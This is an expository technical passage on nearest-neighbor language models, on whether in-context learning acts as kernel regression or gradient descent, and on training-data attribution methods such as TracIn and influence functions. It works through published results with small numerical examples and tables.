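An ordinary transformer keeps no list of its training examples, but researchers can give it one. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the nearest-neighbor language model, a trained transformer that also searches a stored text each time it predicts a word. The stored text can be the network's own training text, which allows a direct test of whether the network already looks up its answers there. If it does, a second lookup should help little.

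### Building and searching the datastore

The method starts from a network that has finished training, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

1. Run the network once over the text. At each position, save the vector that the network computes from the preceding words (the key) and the word that actually came next (the value). The collection of these pairs is the datastore.
2. To predict the next word of a new text, compute the vector for its context in the same way and find the $k$ stored keys closest to it.
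3. Give each of these neighbors a weight of $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the squared distance between its key and the new vector. Add up the weights of neighbors that have the same next word, and divide by the total.
4. Mix the resulting probabilities with the network's own.

If $f(x)$ is the vector for context $x$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbors with keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, steps 3 and 4 are

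$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N},\, v_i = y} e^{-d(k_i, f(x))}}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} e^{-d(k_i, f(x))}}, \qquad p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x).$$

The first formula is Nadaraya and Watson's Gaussian-weighted average, limited to the nearest examples and applied to the network's vectors instead of the raw text.

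Suppose a text breaks off after "Bizet's", and the three nearest contexts are at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3. Their next words are "Carmen", "opera" and "Carmen". The weights, normalized to sum to 1, are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the probability of "Carmen" based on the neighbors is 0.665 + 0.090 = 0.755. If the network's own probability for "Carmen" is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the mixed probability is 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.264.

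Perplexity, the usual measure of such predictions, is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the words that occurred. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely words. Suppose that the network gives the word after "Carmen" a probability of 0.4, but none of the neighbors has that word. Mixing then lowers its probability to 0.3. Perplexity over the two words still improves, from $1/\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.4} = 5$ to $1/\sqrt{0.264 \times 0.3} \approx 3.55$, because the large gain on the first word outweighs the loss on the second.

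### Results on Wikipedia text

Khandelwal and colleagues used a network with 247 million parameters, trained on the 103 million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The datastore had one entry for each of these tokens. Each search returned 1,024 neighbors, and a mixing weight of 0.25 worked best.

| Model | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 18.65 |
| With a cache of the test document | 18.27 |
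| With neighbors from the training text | 16.12 |
| With both | 15.79 |

The best result was a record at the time. The neighbors alone accounted for 2.53 points of the 2.86-point gain, and adding the continuous cache brought the other 0.33. The cache searches earlier parts of the document being predicted rather than the training text, so its contribution has no bearing on whether looking up training examples helps.

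A datastore can also hold text that the network never trained on. A network trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on about 3 billion tokens reached 15.17. The first network reached 13.73 when it could search the 3 billion tokens without training on them.

Some of the gain on WikiText-103 comes from near-copies. One test passage about the Gallipoli campaign also appears almost word for word in the training text. The neighbors gave its next word, "honour", a probability of 0.995, while the network gave it 0.025. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, considered the overlap in vocabulary between the training and test articles too large for a study of rare words, so they made a new test set from documents with many rare phrases. Neighbors lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 XL, a model with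 1.5 billion parameters, from 14.37 to 10.74 on the original test set but only from 17.30 to 15.68 on the new one. (GPT-2's developers had left Wikipedia out of its training data, so both gains include the benefit of new text.)

### Why do the neighbors help?

Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that recognizing similar contexts is easier than predicting the next word. An English speaker knows that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" should have the same continuations, even without knowing any of Dickens's books. A network that has learned this similarity doesn't need to have memorized the titles, because they can be looked up in the datastore.

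They also tested whether memorization inside the network would help as much as looking up neighbors. They trained a second network until it predicted every word of its training text perfectly, leaving out dropout, which limits memorization by randomly switching off units. This perfect recall was of little use without a good measure of similarity. Mixing the second network's predictions with those of the original improved perplexity on the validation set by only 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 for the neighbors.

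Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, examined the gain more closely. In its last step, an ordinary language model compares the context's vector with one learned vector for each word in its vocabulary. The datastore works like a much larger version of this step, with about 5,000 vectors per word. It also uses the context's vector from a slightly earlier point in the final layer. Xu and colleagues mixed a network's predictions with those of several alternatives:

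| Mixed with the network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.75 |
| A network that had memorized the training text | 21.73 |
| One new trained vector per word, compared with the earlier context vector | 20.35 |
| Datastore, exact search | 19.74 |
| Datastore, approximate search | 19.17 |
| A second network trained from a different random start | 18.94 |

The new trained vectors recovered about 55 percent of the datastore's gain without storing any examples. Approximate search, which is faster but sometimes misses the true nearest neighbors, did better than exact search. Xu and colleagues suggest that the imprecision prevents overfitting to text the network has already seen. Tuning how fast the weights fall with distance narrowed the gap between the two search methods but did not close it. Both results count against the idea that the benefit comes mainly from remembering examples exactly.

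The stored examples still contribute something. Perplexity kept falling as the datastore grew from 5 to 100 percent of its full size, whereas giving each word more trained vectors brought no consistent improvement. Mixing in a second network helped at least as much as the datastore, but the datastore also improved a group of several networks, so its benefit goes beyond that of averaging different models.

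Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, ruled out another explanation, the "softmax bottleneck", a limit on the range of predictions that a network's last step can express. They found that neighbors consistently helped when the training text contained causally irrelevant details. Their results suggest that the datastore partly makes up for a weakness in how networks generalize from such text.

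Khandelwal and colleagues also believed that neighbors help most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. Nishida and colleagues found the opposite for rare words. When the correct next word occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the neighbors on average gave it a lower probability than the network did. Most of these rare words were not among the retrieved neighbors.

Retrieval can also help models judge the grammar of sentences with rare words. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) tested whether models give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Neighbors raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on relative clauses from 41 to 70 percent when the sentences contained rare words, and from 89 to 95 percent when the words were common. The two findings may be compatible, because neighbors could help with the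 common words in a sentence that also contains rare ones. The similarity measure had to reflect grammatical structure as well as word meaning. When Liu and Kim retrieved contexts by word meaning alone, accuracy was mostly no better than without retrieval, and sometimes much worse.

### Writing and reasoning

Lower perplexity did not lead to clearly better writing. In *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) had a small GPT-2 model continue Wikipedia passages from their openings, with and without neighbors. Neighbors had lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but three professional English teachers and editors preferred the continuations written without them 51 percent of the time. All three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs, so the test could have missed a small difference. Automatic measures of quality were also mixed.

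One reason is that neighbors raised the probability of the correct word for only 42 percent of tokens and lowered it for the rest. The average still improved because a few of the gains were large, as in the "Carmen" example. A second reason is that a model writing at length searches with its own text, which differs more and more from anything in the datastore. Wang and colleagues found that as the text grew longer, the neighbors' predictions became uncertain faster than the network's own.

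Reasoning often got worse when Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added datastores to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. With a general datastore of 610 million tokens, Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.63 to 9.74, and its accuracy in classifying customer reviews rose from 74.55 to 76.95 percent. But its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.83 to 12.05 percent. With a datastore of mathematics textbooks, the score fell less, to 13.48 percent. Many of the other differences were below one point, and Mistral-7B's GSM8K score hardly changed.

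One problem lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asks for the number of instruments. The network alone correctly answered 11. With retrieved neighbors it answered 10, because that number followed similar contexts in the textbooks, such as "with a total completion time of". The similarity measure found contexts where a number came next, but the right number depended on counting the instruments in the question.

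Failure to find the right entry explains only part of the problem. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from different articles. When Geng and colleagues made sure that the correct answer was always among the neighbors, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 25.14 to 49.85 percent. The model still answered about half the questions wrong, because the neighbors also included wrong answers and the weighted vote doesn't check which answer fits the whole question.

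### Matching exact word sequences

A simpler kind of lookup searches for the exact words of the context and needs no neural network. It finds the longest run of words at the end of the context that also appears in a stored text, then counts which words follow it there. If the last six words never appear in the text but the last five appear four times, and "college" follows them three of those times, then "college" gets a probability of 3/4.

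In *Generalization through Memorization*, a related method that matches short word sequences improved perplexity by only about 0.2 points. Exact matching becomes much more useful when there is more text to search. For *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built a search index of 5 trillion tokens, which works like an alphabetical list of every position in the text and can count a phrase's occurrences in about 20 milliseconds. They tested predictions from one part of it, the 360-billion-token Pile, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. For 47 percent of tokens in human-written documents, the method gave the actual next token a probability above one half. That share rose above 75 percent when the match covered at least 15 preceding tokens. The method was good at finishing long words and common phrases but poor at recalling facts.

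Mixing in these predictions improved every neural model in the main comparison:

| Model | Trained on the Pile? | Perplexity alone | With exact matching in the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | No | 14.61 | 9.93 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | Yes | 8.61 | 7.36 |

GPT-Neo had trained on the same text that the method searched, and it gained much less than GPT-2, a model of similar size. This suggests that GPT-Neo had already learned much, but not all, of what the search could offer. With a larger index, even Llama-2 70B improved from 4.65 to 3.95. But Liu and colleagues warn that the combined model can insert irrelevant words when it generates open-ended text, and they do not consider it ready to replace neural models.

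A successor, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), compresses its index, which makes exact search practical for even larger collections. Such tools can show that a phrase occurs in the training text, but not that an ordinary model's output depended on it.

### Training a network to imitate the lookup

Datastores of neural vectors are large. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports that the one for WikiText-103 takes up nearly 500 gigabytes even with a small GPT-2 model. Recent systems therefore use the datastore only during training. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a datastore from 207 billion tokens and recorded what the neighbors predicted at each position. They then trained a second network, the memory, to reproduce these predictions and to predict the actual next words. The finished system mixes the memory's predictions with those of the original model, without searching the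 datastore.

A model with 410 million parameters and a memory of 6.9 billion parameters scored an average of 37.34 on 17 benchmarks, slightly higher than a model with 12 billion parameters. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of imitating a lookup, because the memory began as a trained language model of the same size that scored 36.30 by itself. A more informative test compared adding a memory to a model with adding an ordinary language model of the same size, trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. On a set of biology tasks, the ordinary model raised the score from 5.39 to 13.00, and the memory raised it to 23.21. On legal tasks, the difference was much smaller, with scores of 29.10 with the ordinary model and 30.78 with the memory.

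The biology memory's top prediction matched the neighbors' top prediction in about 87 percent of a sample of contexts from its training data. A network can therefore come close to the answers of a lookup without a list to search. The memory also reproduced training text more often than the ordinary model did. Given the first eight tokens of an answer from the training data, it continued with exactly the next 16 tokens in 49.7 percent of cases, compared with 42.4 percent for the ordinary model. Training on the neighbors' predictions thus led to a different model from ordinary training on the same text.

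### Is an ordinary model already a lookup?

Mixing in the weighted vote of the nearest training contexts, as measured by the network's own vectors, lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, so the ordinary network was not already carrying out this particular lookup. If its prediction had already been that vote, mixing the two would have averaged a probability with itself and left it unchanged: $\lambda p + (1-\lambda)p = p$.

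A defender of the lookup reading can reply that the network uses a different measure of similarity. The path kernel, for example, compares gradients over the whole course of training, while the datastore compares vectors from the finished network. Two lookups with different measures would make different errors, so averaging their predictions could help. The experiment with a second network supports this reply, because adding another network of the same design helped slightly more than adding the datastore. Two predictors can therefore be of the same kind and still differ enough that combining them helps.

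The defender can also say that a network's memory is a compressed and imperfect copy of its training text. The keys in the WikiText-103 datastore contain about 105 billion numbers, while the network has 247 million parameters. On this view, the datastore should help larger networks less. Xu and colleagues did find that it lowered perplexity by 2.29 points for a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters but by only 0.80 for one with 774 million. However, the gain would also shrink if larger networks learned better general procedures. The idea of an imperfect copy also fits poorly with the network that memorized its training text perfectly but was almost no help as a substitute for the datastore.

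Neither reply explains the similarity measure. The nearest-neighbor model works well because training has taught the network to give similar vectors to contexts with similar continuations, including many that share few words. The datastore can supply a novel's title after "Dickens wrote" only if the network has learned that a stored sentence beginning "Dickens is the author of" is relevant.

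## Is learning from examples in a prompt a form of kernel regression or gradient descent?

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains three film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the model will usually label a fourth correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that the model improves at a task using examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Because the examples are already in the prompt, attention can compare the new input with each of them without the datastore that the nearest-neighbor language model needed to consult its training text.

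One account of in-context learning is that the model performs kernel regression, averaging the examples' labels and giving more weight to examples similar to the query. Another is that the model acts as if it had trained a small model on the examples by gradient descent. For a single attention layer, both accounts can describe the same calculation.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

The gradient-descent account draws on a construction that von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues published in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Suppose the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and a small linear model $f(x) = Wx$ starts at $W = 0$. If the loss is half the average squared error, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

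$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i^\top, \qquad f(x) = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

This is the dual form of a linear layer again, with the examples in the prompt in place of past training inputs. Linear attention, which is attention without softmax, can therefore compute it. The construction sets up the layer as follows:

1. Each example is a single token, the vector $(x_i, y_i)$. The new input is the token $(x, 0)$, with a zero in place of the unknown label.
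2. The key and query matrices keep the input part of a token and erase the label, so the product of key and query is $x_i \cdot x$.
3. The value matrix erases the input part and reverses the sign of the label, which gives $-y_i$.
4. A last matrix multiplies the sum by $\eta/N$, and the layer adds the result to the token.

The label entry of the new token, which was zero, now contains the prediction of the gradient step with its sign reversed.

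Suppose the example pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the step size $\eta/N$ is 0.2. Gradient descent moves the weight from 0 to 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the output at input 3 is 6. Attention multiplies the query 3 by the keys 1 and 2, which gives 3 and 6, and then computes 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6. Attention produces the same output without computing the weight 2, and the transformer's own parameters stay the same.

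The sum is also a kernel machine over the prompt, with a linear kernel and weights 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. These are the same weights as in the linear kernel machine that doubled any number. If a feed-forward layer first turns each input into a list of features $m(x)$, the kernel becomes $m(x_i) \cdot m(x)$, and the same construction can fit curves as well as straight lines.

The exact answer in this example depends on the step size. With the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same layer gives a weight of 0.2 × (2×1 + 6×3) = 4 and an output of 12 for input 3, twice the correct value. A layer with fixed weights uses the same step size for every prompt, so training can only find the value that works best on average.

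### Several layers

The reversed sign in the construction is useful when there are several layers. Each layer updates the example tokens as well as the new one, and subtracts from each label the part that the gradient step has already explained. The next layer then works on what is left. With a step size of 0.1, three layers do the following:

| Layer | Labels at the start | Added to the prediction at 3 | Prediction at 3 |
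|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 |

These predictions correspond to the weights 1, 1.5 and 1.75, the same sequence that gradient descent produced on these pairs in the one-parameter model. The two accounts differ here because a plain kernel average uses the labels once, while repeated gradient steps keep correcting the remaining errors. Von Oswald and colleagues regard the kernel-average view as limited because it comes from looking at only one layer.

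### What softmax changes

Standard attention applies softmax to the scores. If the values are the labels, its output is a normalized kernel average, like the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, with $e^{x \cdot x'}$ as the kernel. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the output at input 3 is about 3.91, and it never exceeds 4 for any input. Removing softmax changes how the layer extrapolates, so results about linear attention don't automatically carry over to ordinary transformers.

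In classification, however, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) showed in *Softmax > Linear* that a softmax attention layer can also perform a gradient step. Suppose a classifier's weights all start at zero, so that every class has the same probability. One gradient step on the cross-entropy loss then raises each class's score in proportion to the total similarity between the new input and the examples of that class. Softmax attention computes the same totals, using a Gaussian kernel if all inputs have the same norm, but divides them by the new input's total similarity to all the examples. This amounts to a gradient step whose size depends on the new input.

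For instance, suppose two examples of class A have similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 to the new input, and one example of class B has a similarity of 0.2. The votes are then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If we multiply the votes by 5 to get scores, the probability of class A is about 95 percent. If all the similarities were a hundred times smaller, a step of fixed size would give class A only 51 percent. Softmax attention would still give it 95 percent, because it divides each similarity by their total, so only the ratios matter.

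Dragutinović and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on prompts with 100 labeled points from five classes. Most of the softmax layers closely matched this adaptive gradient step. Some instead attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels, which is hard to describe as retrieving similar cases. Training also adjusted the kernel width to the task, which mattered a great deal. When the researchers fixed the width at 1, the adaptive step size brought little benefit. A kernel step with the best width and a fixed step size was nearly as accurate as the full softmax layer, though its predictions were less confident.

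### What small transformers learn to do

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of regression tasks. Each prompt had 10 input-output pairs from a new random linear function with 10-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 new tasks, the layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent at the best step size, and both methods failed in the same way when inputs were larger than in training. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched the hand-built ones, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged.

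This result also has a theoretical explanation. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step. The match is less surprising than it first seems because the layer has so little capacity.

The match was looser in more realistic designs. A single softmax head performed worse than a gradient step. Two heads nearly matched the gradient step's loss, because one can subtract much of the distortion that softmax introduces in the other. Linear networks with several layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behavior fitted a modified form of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer, which makes a single step size work better across all directions.

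In most of these experiments, each token contained both an input and its label, whereas in ordinary text they are separate tokens. When the researchers trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, the first layer learned to copy each label next to its input, and the full network matched one gradient step instead of two. They got this to work only with softmax in the first layer.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained full transformers on prompts of 40 input-output pairs from random linear functions with eight-dimensional inputs. They compared the predictions of the best model, which had 16 layers, with those of several standard methods. The closest match was ordinary least squares, which finds the linear function with the smallest total squared error. The average squared difference between its predictions and the model's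 was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples.

With fewer than eight examples, many linear functions fit the prompt perfectly. For instance, if the only example has input (1, 1) and label 2, the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit. By convention, least squares uses the shortest weight vector, here (1, 1), and the transformer's predictions matched that solution. When the researchers added noise to the labels, the predictions were closest to those of ridge regression, which also penalizes large weights. The best-matching penalty was the one that statistical theory gives for that amount of noise.

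The best description also changed with the number of layers:

| Layers | Closest standard method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the match was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Ordinary least squares |

These results suggest that transformers can learn a standard regression method, but not that the method has to be gradient descent. Least squares can be computed in several ways, and we can't tell from similar outputs which one a model uses. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained separate networks to read quantities out of the model's internal vectors. These networks could recover the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. Gradient descent and solving the equations directly both use that sum, so this evidence doesn't identify the method either.

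The comparison with nearest neighbors tests the lookup reading more directly. Least squares matched the transformer much better than averaging the labels of the three closest examples did, whether or not closer examples got more weight. The model used the examples in its prompt to fit a linear rule that also applies far from them. That rule can still be written as a kernel machine over the prompt, because the shortest least-squares weight vector is a weighted sum of the example inputs.

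### Kernel regression in a language model

The models in these experiments trained only on regression problems, whereas Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained on ordinary text. Their theory assumes that random processes with hidden states generate this text, and that each task has its own starting state. Under this assumption, the ideal prediction approaches a kernel-weighted average of the prompt's labels as the number of examples grows. Some error remains, and it is larger for tasks that differ more from the training text.

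They then looked for such an average inside the model. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. For every head, they averaged the examples' labels, weighting each label by how strongly the final token attended to its example. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative, the best head's average reproduced 89.2 percent of the model's answers according to the paper's text, or 86.4 percent according to its summary table. For four other two-way classification tasks, the best heads reproduced between 73 and 84 percent.

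This is suggestive, but random guessing would match about half the answers in a two-way task, and the best of 448 heads will score well partly by luck. The analysis also did not alter the heads to see whether the answers changed. A head might attend to the positive examples because earlier layers had already classified the review as positive. The figures for MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, are also hard to reconcile. GPT-J was right 38.3 percent of the time, the average from the best overall head was right 80.8 percent of the time, and the two agreed 62.2 percent of the time. If both were scored on the same test items, they could have agreed on at most 57.5 percent.

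Han and colleagues acknowledge two facts that a kernel average does not explain. The order of the examples can affect a language model's answers, but it does not affect an average. Models are also fairly robust to random labels in the prompt, whereas an average of random labels would contain no information about the task. Han and colleagues suggest that models also rely on knowledge from training, and that the examples serve partly as cues.

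### Where language models differ from gradient descent

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) make the most direct criticism of the gradient-descent account in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They distinguish the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task from the claim that language models trained on ordinary text do so on any task. The constructions prove only the first claim. The experiments with small transformers don't establish the second, because those models were trained on exactly the kind of prompts used to test them.

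Shen and colleagues also object to the hand-built weights. The factor $\eta/N$ depends on the number of examples, but a trained layer's weights are fixed. With fixed weights, listing the same two pairs twice in the worked example would raise the output at input 3 from 6 to 12. Softmax attention avoids this problem because it divides the attention weights by their total.

Another objection is that the construction requires key and query matrices in which more than 99.99 percent of entries are zero, while the matrices in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, have far fewer entries near zero. This objection seems weaker because, as Von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction. Expressing the token vectors in rotated coordinates would also fill the construction's matrices with nonzero entries without changing what the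 layer computes.

A test of order sensitivity gives more direct evidence. Plain gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders and found that its output probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned language models on the examples and compared the results with in-context learning. Fine-tuning and in-context learning changed the models' output probabilities differently, and the differences varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

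These findings are good evidence that reading examples is not equivalent to fine-tuning the language model on them. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that some layers perform gradient steps on a small model inside the network. In a language model, the vector for each example depends on the text before it, so reordering the examples changes the keys and values that a later layer receives. The final answer could therefore depend on the order of the examples even if that layer ignored the order of its inputs.

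### Where the similarity measure comes from

Like the Hopfield results, these accounts describe comparisons with items in the prompt, not with training examples. They also don't explain how training produced the similarity measure, though the accuracy of the predictions depends heavily on it. When Han and colleagues ran kernel regression on the SST-2 reviews with similarities from two standard sentence encoders, accuracy was 50 and 52 percent, about the same as guessing. With similarities from GPT-J's best head, it was 79 percent. The averaging was the same each time, so the gain came from a measure that GPT-J had learned from its training text.

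*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) examines what a model gains by learning more of its nonlinear processing. In its tasks, the label is a curved function of the input's position along one direction, which changes from prompt to prompt. The paper compares a "kernel learner", which applies fixed nonlinear features to each input and then uses linear attention, with a "feature learner", which uses linear attention on the raw inputs and then applies a learned function to the result. Training adjusts the attention weights in both models.

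They trained both on prompts from only 24 tasks with 32-dimensional inputs. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

| Training prompts | Learner | Error on the 24 training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 36,864 | Feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |

With enough training prompts, the kernel learner did better on tasks it had seen, but it remained much worse on new ones. Gu and colleagues also proved that, when training data and tasks are plentiful, the number of prompt examples it needs to learn the quadratic part of a function grows with the square of the input dimension, while the number the feature learner needs grows only in proportion to the dimension. For 32 dimensions, that is roughly 1,000 examples versus 32, ignoring constants. However, the feature learner's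 error can rise when prompts are much longer than those it trained on. The comparison covers only one layer of linear attention, so it may not hold for deep softmax transformers.

### Comparing whole prompts

A kernel machine can also learn in context by comparing the entire current prompt with stored training prompts. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, fitted machines with fixed kernels to prompts from a limited set of linear regression tasks. Each training example was a whole prompt, with its input-output pairs and its new input joined into one long vector.

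There are two ideal solutions. The memorizing solution assumes that every prompt comes from one of the training tasks, and averages those tasks according to how well each fits the prompt. The generalizing solution performs ridge regression on the pairs in the prompt, without using the list of training tasks. Suppose the training tasks are lines through zero with slopes 1 and 2.5, and the prompt contains (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line with slope 2. If the labels have a noise variance of 0.25, the memorizing solution puts nearly all its weight on slope 2.5 and predicts 7.5 at input 3. Ridge regression predicts 5.7, which is much closer to the correct value of 6.

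Minimizing the training loss favors the memorizing solution, so it is puzzling that models ever handle new tasks. Turnbull and Simon explain this by arguing that a kernel machine learns simple parts of a function first. With few training prompts, it learns the average training task. With more, it learns terms that multiply three entries of the prompt, such as $y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$ in the gradient-step formula, and these come close to the generalizing solution. With more still, it learns the complicated terms that pull its answers toward the nearest training task. In their account, the machine generalizes at the middle stage because it has not yet learned these last terms. Experiments with up to 50,000 prompts matched the theory, and Turnbull and Simon used the theory to predict the later stages.

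Turnbull and Simon conclude that in-context learning does not require feature learning, though feature learning makes it more efficient. The mean and spread of the training tasks are enough for the generalizing solution, while memorization depends on finer statistics of their distribution. In transformers, which can learn features, removing those finer statistics without changing the number of tasks substantially delayed memorization. Whether a model applies a general method to its prompt or relies on the tasks it trained on can therefore depend on how those tasks are distributed and when training stops.

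## How many training examples does a prediction depend on?

The kernel formulas write a network's output as a sum with one term for each training example, whether the output is a famous speech or the solution to a new equation. The form of the sum doesn't determine how large each term is. In a nearest-neighbor lookup, one example supplies the whole answer. A language model's prediction could also come from a single passage, or combine small contributions from millions of passages. One way to find out is training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output.

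### Removal and retraining

The most direct test is to leave some examples out, train the model again and see what it does without them. If $f(D)$ is the loss on a query after training on the dataset $D$, the effect of removing a set of examples $S$ is

$$f(D \setminus S) - f(D).$$

Measuring this for every passage in a language model's training text would take millions of training runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effects with cheaper methods and retrain only to check the estimates. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe the usual check:

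1. Draw several random subsets of the training data, each containing, for example, 1 percent of it.
2. Remove each subset in turn, retrain, and record the loss on the query.
3. Predict the same losses from the estimated scores, and compute the rank correlation between predictions and results.

This correlation, the linear datamodeling score, is 1 if the predictions rank the subsets perfectly and about 0 if they do no better than chance.

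Removing one training example at a time can understate dependence when the data are redundant. The model $f(x) = wx$ learns $w = 2$ from the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), but it would learn the same value from either pair alone. Removing one pair changes nothing, so by this test the prediction depends on neither, even though the model would have nothing to learn from if both were removed.

### TracIn

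TracIn, a method that Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, addresses a different question: how much did the loss on the query fall in the training steps that used a given example? The practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_j\, \nabla \ell(w_j, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_j, z').$$

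Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the query with its correct answer, and $w_j$ and $\eta_j$ are the parameters and learning rate at checkpoint $j$. Each term contains the tangent kernel multiplied by the error factors $\ell'$ for the example and the query. The sum approximates Domingos's loss-weighted path kernel, except that it also includes the error on the query, because it tracks the loss on the query instead of the network's output.

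In the ideal version of TracIn, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss. In the doubling model, training from $w = 0$ in very small steps lowers the loss on the query (3, 6) from 18 to 0. TracIn attributes 3.6 of this fall to the pair (1, 2) and 14.4 to the pair (2, 4), although removing either pair would not have changed the final loss. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage when the data contain near copies, because the copies can matter together even if deleting one makes no difference.

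### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removal from the finished model. The question is how the trained parameters would respond if one example counted slightly less in the loss. For a model at the minimum of its average loss over $N$ examples, the predicted effect of removing example $z$ on a quantity $f$ is

$$f(w_{-z}) - f(w) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(w)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(w, z).$$

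The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat, because the parameters can move farther in them.

Suppose the training pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 5), which no line through zero fits exactly. The best weight is 2.4, so the output at 10 is 24.

| Pair removed | Output at 10, estimated by influence function | Output at 10 after retraining |
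|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 24.8 | 25 |
| (2, 5) | 23.2 | 20 |

The estimate assumes a small change to the training set, but here each removal takes away half the data. Removing one example from millions is a much smaller change, but neural networks bring other problems. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and there may be many minima. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the estimates then approximate the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit an example slightly better, while penalizing changes to its parameters and its other outputs. Because this effect is local to the finished model, the estimates could miss large reorganizations during training, such as those behind delayed generalization.

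The Hessian of a large model is also far too big to compute, so researchers approximate it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute the poor results to these approximations and to incomplete training, and add that a change in the parameters need not lead to a corresponding change in behavior.

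### Following the whole training run

MAGIC computes its derivative exactly. It works backward through every step of a training run, keeping the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. The question is how this particular run would have ended if an example had counted slightly more or less. If $\omega_i$ is the weight of example $i$ in the training loss, normally 1, the predicted effect of removing a set $S$ is

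$$-\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_i}.$$

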